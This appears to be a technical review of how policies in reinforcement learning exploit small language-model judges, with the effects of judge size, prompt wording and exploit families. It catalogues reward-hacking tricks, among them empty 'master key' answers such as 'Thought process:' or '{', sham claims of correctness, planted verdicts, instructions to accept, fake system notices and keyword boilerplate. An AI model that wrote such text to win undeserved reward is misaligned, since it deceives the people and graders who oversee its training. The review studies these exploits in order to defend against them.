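# Reward hacking of small LLM judges: prompts, exploits and the effect of judge strength

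## How a judge's mistakes become rewards

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers improve a language model after its initial training. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, the grader can be an ordinary program that compares the final result with a known one or runs the code against tests. Many tasks have no such program, so developers often use a second language model as the grader. The model being trained is usually called the policy, and the model that grades it is called the judge.

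When a judge accepts a wrong answer, the answer gets the same reward as a correct one, and the policy can learn to produce more answers like it. The policy can then raise its reward without doing the task better, which is called reward hacking.

### One training step

Most recent experiments on the problem use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one training step into four stages. The policy writes several answers to the same question. The judge gives each answer a reward, for instance 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. The algorithm turns each reward into an "advantage" by comparing it with the rest of the group:

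advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

An update then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the model becomes more like the answers marked as correct (here, by the judge) and less like the others.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) write in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, that "GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives". Suppose the policy writes eight answers and the judge accepts two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If one of the accepted answers is wrong, the update still strengthens it as much as the correct one. If a rejected answer is correct, the update weakens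 it.

Because each answer is compared with the others in its group, every advantage is zero when the judge accepts all eight answers or none, and the policy learns nothing from that question. If the judge accepts only one, that answer gets a large advantage. Mistaken acceptances are therefore more dangerous on hard questions, where few other answers are accepted.

### What the judge sees and what it returns

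Some judges receive a known correct answer along with the question and the policy's answer. Such a judge, or a rule-based program that does the same job, is called a verifier. It mainly compares the two answers, and must recognise, for example, that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same. A reference-free judge receives only the question and the policy's answer.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of how much harder it is to judge an answer without a reference. Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. A reference-free judge with 7 billion parameters accepted the answer. It had to redo the sum or go by how the solution looked, whereas a judge given the reference answer would only have had to compare 31 with 41.

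Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that reference-free judges generally score plausibility instead of correctness unless they must first commit to their own answer. The problem is worst when the judge does not know enough to answer the question itself. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites earlier work by Krumdick and colleagues in which judges without a reference struggled on such questions. Giving the judge a reference answer removes that difficulty but does not make the judge safe, since some verifiers accept a single bracket as an answer.

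Judges also differ in what they return. The simplest verdict is yes or no. But a language model computes a score for every word it might write next, so a developer can also see how much higher it scores "Yes" than "No". Wang converted the difference between those two scores to a number between 0 and 1 and used that as the reward. GRPO works with either form because it only compares answers within a group.

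The choice between yes/no verdicts and numeric scores still matters. If the judge gives yes/no verdicts and accepts all eight answers in a group, the policy learns nothing from that group. Numeric scores can still differ by how convincing each answer is, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even small differences, so training keeps pushing the policy to look right after every answer has passed. Counting errors under a numeric score also requires a threshold for acceptance. Before training, Wang set it at the level where the judge accepted 80% of correct answers.

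### Counting a judge's errors

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires gold labels, which are trusted records of whether each answer is correct. Neither the policy nor the judge has access to these labels. The counts below are from an invented but realistic case in which the policy writes 1,000 answers and gets 200 right.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 194 | 6 | 200 |
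| Wrong answers | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| All answers | 914 | 86 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, 194 of 200, or 0.97. The false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects, 6 of 200, or 0.03. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, 720 of 800, or 0.90. The FPR is easy to confuse with the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is 720 of 914, or 0.79.

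All of these rates depend on the threshold. A stricter one lowers the FPR but also makes the judge reject more correct answers. The AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect ranking. Before training, the judges in Wang's experiments had AUCs between 0.68 and 0.89, so plausibility did carry some information about correctness. But little of that information may survive training. In one of Zhou's runs, the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates fell from 0.31 to 0.06.

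For reward hacking, the most telling single figure is the judge–truth gap, the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Zhou derives it from the error rates in two lines. The judge accepts correct answers at a rate of 1 minus the false-negative rate (FNR), and wrong answers at the FPR, so

share accepted = accuracy × (1 − FNR) + (1 − accuracy) × FPR

Subtracting the accuracy from both sides leaves

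judge–truth gap = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × FNR

With the figures from the table, this is 0.80 × 0.90 − 0.20 × 0.03 = 0.714. The judge marks 91% of the answers as correct, although only 20% are.

Zhou's own experiment was similar. A model with 4 billion parameters answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without a reference, and then trained on those judgments. It was trained with preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, rather than GRPO. The share of accepted answers rose from 0.72 to 0.94 and the FPR from 0.65 to 0.91, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. The gap between the share of accepted answers and accuracy was already 0.51 before training and grew to about 0.74.

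Since the FPR cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − accuracy. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer with little reasoning, which left room for a large gap. When the model reasoned step by step, its starting accuracy was 0.84 and the gap after training was only 0.09. The FPR was 0.54, so the judge was still accepting more than half of the wrong answers, but the gap was small because there were few of them. The gap can even be zero for a poor judge, because the two kinds of error can cancel. If half of all answers are correct and the judge misjudges 20% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones, it accepts exactly half. The gap is therefore of limited use without the FPR.

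### Why an accepted error is not noise

Random errors in the reward roughly average out. If a judge accepts wrong answers purely by chance, no feature of a wrong answer predicts whether it will be accepted, and correct answers still earn more on average as long as the true-positive rate exceeds the FPR. In the mathematical model of Rad and colleagues, such errors slow learning but don't change its end result. Gupta and Joshi find that experimental results are mostly consistent with this, although random errors can lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or when a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point.

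A language model's errors are seldom random in this sense. They depend on the answer's wording, format or apparent care, which the policy can change. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors by planting each kind in an otherwise perfect checker for sums with decimals. Random errors delayed learning but left the final result about the same. A checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen word did lasting damage, and the extent depended on the word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy put it in front of mostly sound working, and its accuracy stalled below the level reached with an error-free checker. When the word was "python", the policy began writing Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

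The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes well. One planted flaw accepted answers close to the true value, and its FPR climbed to nearly 1 within about 50 steps. Egashira and colleagues then narrowed the flaw to accept only near misses on one side of the true value. This allowed a strict subset of the original errors and lowered the initial FPR, yet training ended worse. The mechanism should carry over to real judges because it needs only a mistake that the policy can repeat, but the size of the damage may not, since the task was simple and the flaws were artificial.

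*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes that mechanism mathematically. The reward counts every answer the judge accepts, including wrong ones. For example, if the judge accepts 50% of answers and 20% of those are wrong, then 40% of all answers are both accepted and correct. If training raises acceptance to 80% but 60% of the accepted answers are now wrong, the reward rises by 30 points while the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct falls by 8 points, to 32%.

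In Moya and colleagues' analysis, two effects determine whether the wrong share grows. The first is that accepted errors are reinforced in proportion to their current share. The second is a side effect of learning to be correct, which may favour accepted errors or work against them. If it works against them strongly enough, the wrong share shrinks, so exploitation tends to happen but is not certain. They also prove that accepted errors cannot be identified from the training record alone (the questions, answers and verdicts), because a judge that never erred could have produced the same record.

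An error rate measured on ordinary answers therefore tends to understate the rate later in training. Wang measured this directly with reference-free judges and a policy of 0.5 billion parameters. The false positive rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter judge rose from 0.45 before training to 0.99 late in training, and that of a 7-billion-parameter judge rose from 0.16 to 0.47. Errors may not increase until later in training. When Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, trained a policy on an arithmetic puzzle, the judge at first rejected nearly all wrong answers under each of four prompts. Under three of the prompts, the share of wrong answers it rejected later dropped sharply as the policy found ways to fool the judge.

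### Size, capability and robustness

"Small" in this literature means roughly 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Researchers use small judges mostly because of cost, since the judge must grade every answer the policy writes. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 answers per question. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) ran much smaller experiments, but its 256 answers per step for 300 steps still required 76,800 verdicts per run. Speed also matters. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that a judge of 1.5 billion parameters added 25.7% to training time, even though it read only the answers that a rule-based program had already rejected. Simonds and colleagues used a much larger judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and stopped the run while the policy was still improving because of the price of access.

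People who discuss whether a "stronger" judge is safer often conflate size, capability and robustness, but a judge can be high on one and low on another. Size is the number of parameters. Capability is how well the judge tells correct from wrong answers on ordinary material, measured by AUC or accuracy. Robustness is how well the judge keeps rejecting wrong answers once a policy is training against it.

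In Wang's results, judges of nearly equal size from different developers differed widely in robustness. Against the same small policy, the FPR rose to 0.47 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.76 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.89 for OLMo-2-7B. The initial FPR did not predict the difference between the Llama and OLMo judges, which started at 0.28 and 0.27.

A more accurate verifier can also be easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared a verifier of 1.5 billion parameters with a version of it that had extra training in verification. The extra training raised accuracy from 0.933 to 0.979, but on hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate verifier in all three runs and the original in only one. Lyu and colleagues had first seeded the policies with known exploits. The seeding was the same for both verifiers, but because of it the runs do not show how often a policy would find such exploits unaided.

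Simonds and colleagues concluded more broadly that small judges need careful prompts to prevent exploitation, while stronger models make reliable judges with less effort. Their evidence does not isolate the cause, because the judge's size and training, the policy and the task all changed together. They compared prompts for the small judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, on the arithmetic puzzle, whereas GPT-4o graded a different policy on integration problems.

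## What policies write to fool a judge

The text that earns an undeserved reward ranges from a single punctuation mark to a full solution with one wrong step. It can be sorted by what the judge mistakes for correctness. Some answers are empty, and the judge fills in the missing result. Some state that they are correct, or imitate the grader's verdict. Others use vocabulary that the judge rewards, or reach a wrong result through fluently written steps.

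Policies found some of these exploits on their own during training. Researchers wrote others by hand to test whether judges would accept them. These tests measure what the judge accepts, but an exploit affects training only if the policy also learns to write it.

### Empty answers

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that they came across the simplest exploit when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, using Qwen2.5-72B, a model ten times as large, to judge each answer against a reference answer. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and contained only openers that normally come before a solution, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". When the researchers gave the finished policy 5,000 new questions, 94% of its answers were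 "Thought Process:" with nothing after it, and another 3% were "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of the answers as correct.

Zhao and colleagues call such strings "master keys", meaning that they contain no solution but a judge accepts them across many questions. To find out how common the weakness was, they tested ten strings on a range of judges: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, the three openers above, and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each string as the answer to every question in five benchmarks, about 18,000 questions in all. Three of the benchmarks cover mathematics, with grade-school problems (GSM8K), high-school competition problems (MATH) and problems from a harder US contest (AIME). The other two, Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning, cover general subjects. None of the strings answers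 any of the questions, so every acceptance is a false positive.

The general-purpose models received the question, the reference answer and the string, and could reply only YES or NO. Their prompt instructed them to reply NO if the solution was unclear or incomplete. The specialised verifiers, fine-tuned to compare answers with references, used their own prompts. The averages below cover all ten strings and all five benchmarks.

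| Judge | Type | Average FPR (%) | Worst FPR (%) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | general | 80.6 | 95.1 | blank space, AIME |
| Llama3-8B | general | 76.9 | 92.0 | blank space, AIME |
| Qwen2.5-72B | general | 66.8 | 90.9 | "Solution", AIME; "Thought process:", GSM8K |
| GPT-4o | general | 14.6 | 53.6 | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Qwen2.5-7B | general | 12.6 | 31.0 | "Solution", MATH |
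| Claude 4 Sonnet | general | 12.4 | 57.7 | blank space, MATH |
| OpenAI o1 | general | 6.0 | 37.3 | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Omni-Judge | specialised | 14.3 | 54.1 | "Thought process:", Multi-subject RLVR |
| General-Verifier | specialised | 9.7 | 87.0 | "Thought process:", AIME |
| Multi-sub RM | specialised | 1.1 | 11.5 | blank space, NaturalReasoning |

More parameters did not reliably help, as the two Qwen models show. The specialised verifiers did better on average than most general models, but a low average error rate can hide a serious weakness. General-Verifier accepted a full stop on at most 1.3% of the questions in any benchmark, yet it accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of the AIME problems. Results also varied by subject. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted under 1% of the strings on Multi-subject RLVR and 28% on AIME. Testing either judge with one string on one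 benchmark could easily have led someone to conclude that it was safe.

Software can find more master keys by looking for phrases similar to the known ones. Zhao and colleagues also reduced the rates to nearly zero by fine-tuning verifiers on solutions cut off after the first sentence.

All the judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. Lyu and colleagues tried 14 strings, including "{" and "Thought process:", on two Qwen models from 2026, using 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other strings. Qwen3.6-35B also rejected nearly everything except "{", which it accepted on 84.7% of the problems. A newer judge may therefore resist almost every known string and still accept one often enough for a policy to exploit it.

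An empty answer can pass because the judge supplies the missing content. Huang and colleagues recorded an example while training a policy against a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that they had fine-tuned to check mathematics answers. One question asked for a sum that equals 0.3, and the policy answered only "{". In its written reasoning, the verifier treated this as a set containing 0.3, a number it took from the reference answer. It then judged the set equivalent to the number and accepted the answer.

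Zhao and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in their largest judges. They think these judges tend to solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own answer, so the policy's output hardly matters. They saw Claude 4 Sonnet do this in some cases, but the explanation remains a hypothesis.

In the run with the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, the policy also learned to answer with long strings of random characters. In one case, the correct answer was 2039191, and the verifier copied out the policy's random string and then marked the two as equivalent without giving a reason. After about 450 steps, the verifier's rewards diverged from GPT-4o's grades for the policy's answers, and accuracy later collapsed.

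### Claims, planted verdicts and disguises

Huang and colleagues started with the lone symbols and the gibberish and added 11 more families of deceptive text by hand. For each of 471 problems from DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, they picked one string at random from every family. Sixteen judges compared these strings with the reference answers. The table shows the percentage of strings that each of four of these judges accepted. Qwen2.5-7B is a general model, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a version specialised in mathematics. R1-Distill-Verifier is the fine-tuned verifier from the collapsed run, and xVerify-3B is another fine-tuned verifier.

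| What the judge mistakes for correctness | Content of the answer | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | xVerify-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An empty answer | lone symbols, such as "{" | 8.3 | 29.7 | 29.5 | 0.2 |
| | 1,000 random characters | 0.0 | 9.8 | 10.6 | 0.0 |
| A claim to be correct | one word, such as "True" | 0.0 | 5.9 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| | a claim or verdict repeated many times | 2.3 | 16.1 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
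| | a claim backed by supposed authority | 1.9 | 30.2 | 35.0 | 0.2 |
| | a claim with a sham explanation | 7.6 | 61.6 | 27.6 | 1.1 |
| A verdict or instruction | a ready-made verdict | 0.2 | 35.2 | 16.1 | 0.4 |
| | an instruction to accept | 10.6 | 35.5 | 23.4 | 0.9 |
| | a fake system notice | 5.1 | 31.6 | 32.5 | 0.6 |
| A claim or verdict in disguise | HTML or Markdown | 11.5 | 18.7 | 15.5 | 0.6 |
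| | LaTeX, the markup used for formulas | 0.0 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 0.2 |
| | another language | 0.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 0.4 |
| | look-alike letters | 0.4 | 9.6 | 24.4 | 0.2 |
| Average of all 13 | | 3.7 | 22.8 | 18.8 | 0.4 |

No judge accepted a bare one-word claim such as "True" more than 12.7% of the time. Judges accepted the same claim far more often when it came with the outline of a reason, such as a promise to prove it with "the following theorems" but no theorems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted 77.9% of such answers. The three Qwen models specialised in mathematics all did worse on these answers than the general Qwen models of the same size, so skill at mathematics evidently gave no protection against a sham proof. The weakness also appears outside mathematics. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "self-certification" among the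 biases of judges that score open-ended answers against written criteria.

Planted verdicts and instructions work because a judge receives its own instructions, the question and the policy's answer as one continuous text, and can treat part of the answer as if its operator had written it. The planted text may state a verdict, tell the judge to accept the answer or imitate a system message. More subtly, the policy may make up a rule for the judge to respect, for example to justify refusing a request. Fake system notices were the only family of exploits that still had much success against Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted 10.0% of them and at most 1.3% of any other family.

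A planted verdict that copies the judge's own wording can work less well than other exploits. General-Verifier ends its reports with "Final Decision: Yes" or "Final Decision: No", and many of the planted strings contained "Final Decision: Yes". It accepted only 3.6% of the ready-made verdicts, but 28.5% of the sham explanations and 18.1% of the random characters.

The disguised versions hide a short claim or verdict in markup, another language or unusual letters. They were generally less effective than the best undisguised claims, but some judges were especially vulnerable to one type. Qwen2.5-14B accepted 16.4% of the HTML and Markdown strings, compared with an average of 2.2% across all the families. Changing the language can weaken an exploit. In the master-key test, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the Chinese word for "solution" on 68% to 89% of the questions, depending on the benchmark, but the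 Japanese word on 13% to 77%.

Acceptance rates differ widely between tests, even for the same judge. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 67% of the master keys but about 1% of the strings in the 13 families. Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 4% to 24% of the questions in Zhao and colleagues' benchmarks, but on 86% of the problems in Lyu and colleagues' test. The prompts and problems differed between these tests. Lyu and colleagues also found single strings whose rates differed from their family's average by up to 67 percentage points. A published rate is therefore a poor guide to how the same judge will behave with another prompt.

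### Verifiers that output only a verdict

xVerify stands out in the table. It writes only "Correct" or "Incorrect", and its two versions, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, accepted 0.1% and 0.4% of the deceptive answers on average. Huang and colleagues call such a verifier discriminative. They call the other 14 judges generative, because these write out some reasoning before the verdict. The generative judges accepted between 1.2% and 23.7% on average. The conclusion that all of them are highly vulnerable is too strong for three of the larger ones, which accepted less than 2%, but none was as robust as the tiny xVerify.

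Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that text in the policy's answer can steer the judge's written reasoning, as the "{" example illustrates, while a judge that writes no reasoning can't be steered this way. The second is that training a verifier only to separate correct from incorrect answers teaches it to ignore style and other irrelevant features.

The master-key test makes it unlikely that leaving out written reasoning is enough to make a judge robust. Its general-purpose judges also had to reply with a bare YES or NO, but the Llama models and Qwen2.5-72B still accepted most of the empty strings. The robust verifiers in both tests gave a bare verdict and were fine-tuned for verification. Multi-sub RM, one of these, accepted 1.1% of the master keys. General-Verifier, which was also fine-tuned but reasons step by step before its verdict, accepted 9.7%. Omni-Judge, which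 was fine-tuned too and gives its verdict before justifying it, accepted 14.3%. These verifiers also differ in their training data, so the comparison does not show how much the bare verdict and the fine-tuning each contribute.

xVerify also held up when a policy trained against it. Huang and colleagues used the 3-billion-parameter version to grade answers that a rule-based program had rejected. At each checkpoint they reported up to step 550, the average reward stayed within 0.004 of the one based on GPT-4o's grades.

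### Boilerplate in the judge's vocabulary

An exploit can also appear alongside real work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case from software that reviews contracts for legal compliance. The reviewing agent was a language model following written instructions. A second model, the optimiser, repeatedly rewrote those instructions and kept the versions that scored better. Part of the score came from a judge that compared the agent's explanation of a defect with a human reviewer's.

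This judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms and had failed a correct explanation because one expected phrase was missing. In response, the optimiser changed the instructions so that every explanation came inside a fixed preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects.

The optimiser changed the agent's instructions without changing the model, so this was not reinforcement learning, but the pressure was similar because the optimiser tried variations and kept whatever scored higher. Nothing in the record of earlier rewrites had pointed it towards keywords. Egashira and colleagues built an artificial checker to accept any answer containing a chosen word. The flaw here was similar, but it arose by itself in a working system.

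The exact size of the jump is unreliable because Wahi's compliance tests had fewer than 20 cases each and the pass rates come from single runs. More important for judge design, a filter for empty answers would have missed this exploit completely, because the explanations were full-length and on topic. The quality of the underlying review had not changed.

### Fluent work with a mistake in it

The hardest exploit to recognise is a well-presented solution that contains an error, like the earlier one with the faulty sum of 31. It has no suspicious string to search for, so the judge has to find the error.

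*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) measured how much fluent reasoning sways a judge that has no reference answer. Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions benchmark and got 23% of them right. Ten judges then assessed each answer twice, once without the reasoning that led to it and once with it.

As judges, Qwen3-8B and Llama3-70B both accepted more of the wrong answers when they were given the reasoning, even though it should have helped them find mistakes. Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from about half to 86%, and Llama3-70B's rose from 58% to 74%. On grade-school mathematics, Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 40% to 87%, although only 30 of the 500 answers there were wrong.

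One of the factual questions asked who the girl was in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". The reasoning first placed the song on the wrong album, then continued coherently to a confident but wrong name, which weaker judges accepted. Tu and colleagues think such reasoning misleads judges because it stays internally consistent after an early error. To test fluency separately, they inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning. This made nearly all the judges more likely to reject the answer, which suggests that fluency had made them more likely to accept it.

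Stronger judges made better use of the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 29% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 8% with it, but its rate of rejecting correct answers rose from 9% to 44%. When the answers and reasoning came from a more capable model, DeepSeek-V3.1, every judge, including the strong ones, became more inclined to accept wrong answers.

Judges have the same difficulty with longer and more technical work. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that 16 of the 20 largest grading disagreements involved proofs with sophisticated presentation and fundamental logical errors. In Wahi's tests on computer code, a judge gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional style. A human expert gave it 1 because it never released the memory it used and would eventually crash. Another program silently discarded every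 error, and the judge praised this as defensive. The judge had identified the relevant code but treated the defect as a strength, so an instruction to look more carefully would probably not have helped.

*Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that less capable judges may accept very long wrong answers and so mislead the policy during training. In Zhou's self-play experiments, however, the wrong answers that fooled the judge became shorter on average, with a clean structure and faulty arithmetic.

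### Exploits from training and exploits written by hand

Policies found the reasoning openers, lone symbols, gibberish and cleanly written arithmetic errors during training, and an automated optimiser found the keyword boilerplate. Researchers invented most of the bare claims, planted verdicts and disguises. Their high acceptance rates show a weakness in the judge, but a policy that never writes such text cannot be rewarded for it.

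Ordinary policies seldom write answers that match known exploits. Lyu and colleagues searched 174,760 answers from an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter policy for reasoning openers and the 13 families, and found 19 cases. They then trained a policy for 300 steps against R1-Distill-Verifier, the verifier that had failed in the earlier run. The policy produced only 5 such answers out of 76,800, and no exploitation followed. Huang and colleagues saw a similar result with the model they had built that verifier from. It accepted 23.6% of the lone symbols in the static test, yet the policy trained against it never exploited this. They suspected that the policy was too weak to discover the exploit.

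Judges are still worth testing on the hand-written text, because a policy may learn to write it from another source, for instance from examples used in earlier fine-tuning, as in the runs that Lyu and colleagues seeded with known exploits. A policy needs no such examples to produce fluent errors, since it writes one whenever it makes an ordinary mistake in an otherwise presentable solution. A judge that accepts these errors is therefore vulnerable from the first training step.

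## Writing the judge's prompt

### Four prompts for the same puzzle

Simonds and colleagues compared four judge prompts on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The policy gets a list of numbers and must combine them with basic arithmetic to reach a target. From 2, 3, 5 and 7, for example, it can make 19 as (7 × 3) − 2. Finding such an expression takes some searching, but checking one takes only a short calculation, so the task should suit a small judge.

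Simonds and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 7B as both policy and judge. They trained one copy with GRPO, while a second copy stayed fixed and marked each answer correct or incorrect. The judge's prompt contained the numbers, the target and the proposed solution, but no reference answer. A program evaluated each expression to produce the gold labels. The researchers revised their prompts repeatedly to reduce false positives. The prompts ranged from simple ones to a more explicit one designed to prevent reward hacking.

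At first, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers under all four prompts, so a test at that stage would have given no reason to prefer one. The three less explicit prompts later failed. Under them, the policy's reward diverged from the program's grades, and the policy did poorly on the evaluation problems. According to Simonds and colleagues, deceptive formatting and misleading calculations fooled small judges.

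Under the fourth prompt, the judge kept rejecting wrong answers, and the policy improved by about 20% over its starting point. A policy trained with the checking program as its grader improved by about the same amount. Both policies' answers grew longer at similar rates.

The policy, the judge and the task were the same under all four prompts, so the wording is the most likely reason for the different outcomes. Chance can also affect the outcome. Zhou trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on its own judgments five times, changing only the random seed, and reward hacking developed in three of the five runs. Even if no reward hacking develops in one run with a prompt, it may therefore develop in the next.

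Countdown also suits an explicit prompt unusually well, because a few sentences can state everything that makes an answer correct. This is not true of a proof or an essay. The successful prompt was revised several times on the puzzle itself, so a first attempt might do worse. The wording mattered less when GPT-4o was the judge.

### Showing the judge only the final answer

Simonds and colleagues used a pair of tags to separate the policy's final answer from its reasoning, and gave the judge only the text between them. This was meant to stop the policy from swaying the judge with explanations or commentary. The policy still fooled the judge under three of the four prompts, so the tricks must have been inside the tags.

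Removing text is still safer than telling the judge to ignore it. Omni-Judge, one of the specialised verifiers that Zhao and colleagues tested, receives the policy's whole solution, along with a prompt stating that the final answer is in a marked box and that the judge can ignore the steps before it. None of the ten master keys contained a box, yet Omni-Judge accepted them 14.3% of the time. A program that checked for the box first could have rejected them all without calling the judge.

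The policy can respond by writing "Thought process:" inside the box, which leaves the decision to the judge again. But a program can often check the box's contents too, for example by requiring a number when the question asks for one.

When the judge has no reference answer, hiding the reasoning may hide evidence of a mistake. Whether the judge benefits from seeing the reasoning depends on its ability. In experiments by Tu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught more wrong answers when it saw the reasoning, while Qwen3-8B accepted more of them. Showing a small judge only the final answer is therefore usually better.

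### Leaving out the question

A verifier has a reference answer to compare with, so it may not need the question. Zhao and colleagues tested this by running their master keys through two versions of the same prompt. Both told the judge to compare only the final answers and to ignore superficial differences in format, but the second omitted the question. The table gives the average FPR over the ten master keys, in per cent.

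| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-72B, with question | Qwen2.5-72B, without | Qwen2.5-7B, with question | Qwen2.5-7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 0.7 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 2.8 | 22.1 | 6.1 |
| AIME | 54.0 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 50.1 | 15.2 | 2.3 |

On mathematics, leaving out the question nearly eliminated the problem for the larger judge. The smaller judge still accepted the word "Solution" on 22.2% of the MATH problems, down from 31.0% with the question included, a weakness that does not show in the averages.

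Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves, and they see the result as partial support, since a judge can't solve a question it never sees. But on NaturalReasoning, Qwen2.5-72B accepted half of the empty answers even without seeing the question, which suggests that there is also another cause.

Telling the judge not to solve the question is a weaker remedy. General-Verifier, another of the specialised verifiers, has this instruction in its prompt, yet it accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of the AIME problems.

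Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving out the question for mathematics but advise caution elsewhere, because a judge often needs it to decide whether two answers are equivalent. For example, if the reference is "B" and the policy answers "Paris", only the question shows whether Paris was option B. Their comparison covers only false positives on master keys, so before adopting the shorter prompt, a developer would need to measure how many correct answers it causes a judge to reject. A reference-free judge always needs the question, because it has nothing else to compare the answer with.

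### Strict and lenient wording

Telling the judge to be strict did not stop it from accepting most wrong answers in Zhou's experiments on grade-school mathematics. The original prompt described the judge as a strict grader, told it to solve the problem independently and warned it to distrust any instructions inside the answer, but by the end of training the judge accepted 91% of wrong answers. Zhou then added an instruction to recompute the solution and reject when uncertain, and the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers from the trained policy. Making the judge write down its own answer first did work.

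Zhou compared a strict and a lenient judge prompt on computer code. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and hidden tests established which programs worked. Several judges then assessed these same programs without a reference solution. For each problem, Zhou selected one program at random from those the judge had accepted. Zhou then measured the judge–truth gap among the selected programs; the gap is negative when the judge rejects too much.

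Llama-3.1-8B scored −0.106 with the strict prompt and +0.722 with the lenient one. Ministral-3-8B went from −0.094 to +0.155. Gemma-3-12B was too generous with both, at +0.522 and +0.637, although Zhou ran the lenient prompt on a compressed copy of the model, which may account for some of the difference. Zhou describes the change between the prompts as one word of framing. Both prompts were tested on the same programs, so program quality doesn't explain any of these differences.

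The Llama judge's error rates on single programs explain the swing. With a strict prompt, it accepted none of the wrong programs but only 10% of the correct ones. With a more balanced prompt, it accepted 97% of the correct programs and 92% of the wrong ones. The two rates differed by at most 10 percentage points under either prompt, so the wording changed how readily the judge accepted programs but left it about as bad at telling correct ones from wrong ones.

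Neither prompt would be usable for training. Suppose that 30% of the programs are correct, about the share in Zhou's sample, and that GRPO compares them in groups of eight. Under the strict prompt, the judge accepts about 3% of all programs, so at least 78% of the groups contain no accepted program and provide no training signal. Under the balanced prompt, it accepts about 93%, so at least 58% of the groups are accepted in full and also provide no signal. In addition, 69% of the accepted programs are wrong.

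Strictness is easier to control through a numeric score than through the prompt's wording. A developer can collect the judge's scores on labelled answers and use them to choose a threshold, as Wang did. If GRPO uses the scores directly, a prompt that lowers every score by the same amount has no effect on training, because the algorithm subtracts the group mean. The prompt then has to improve how reliably the judge scores correct answers above wrong ones.

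The same pattern appeared in mathematics, where Ministral-3-8B judged its own answers to problems from the 2024 AIME contest. Among the 300 complete, readable answers, the judge–truth gap was 0.143 with the strict prompt and 0.290 with the lenient one. Strict wording helped here, but the judge still overrated its answers.

### How much rewording changes the verdict

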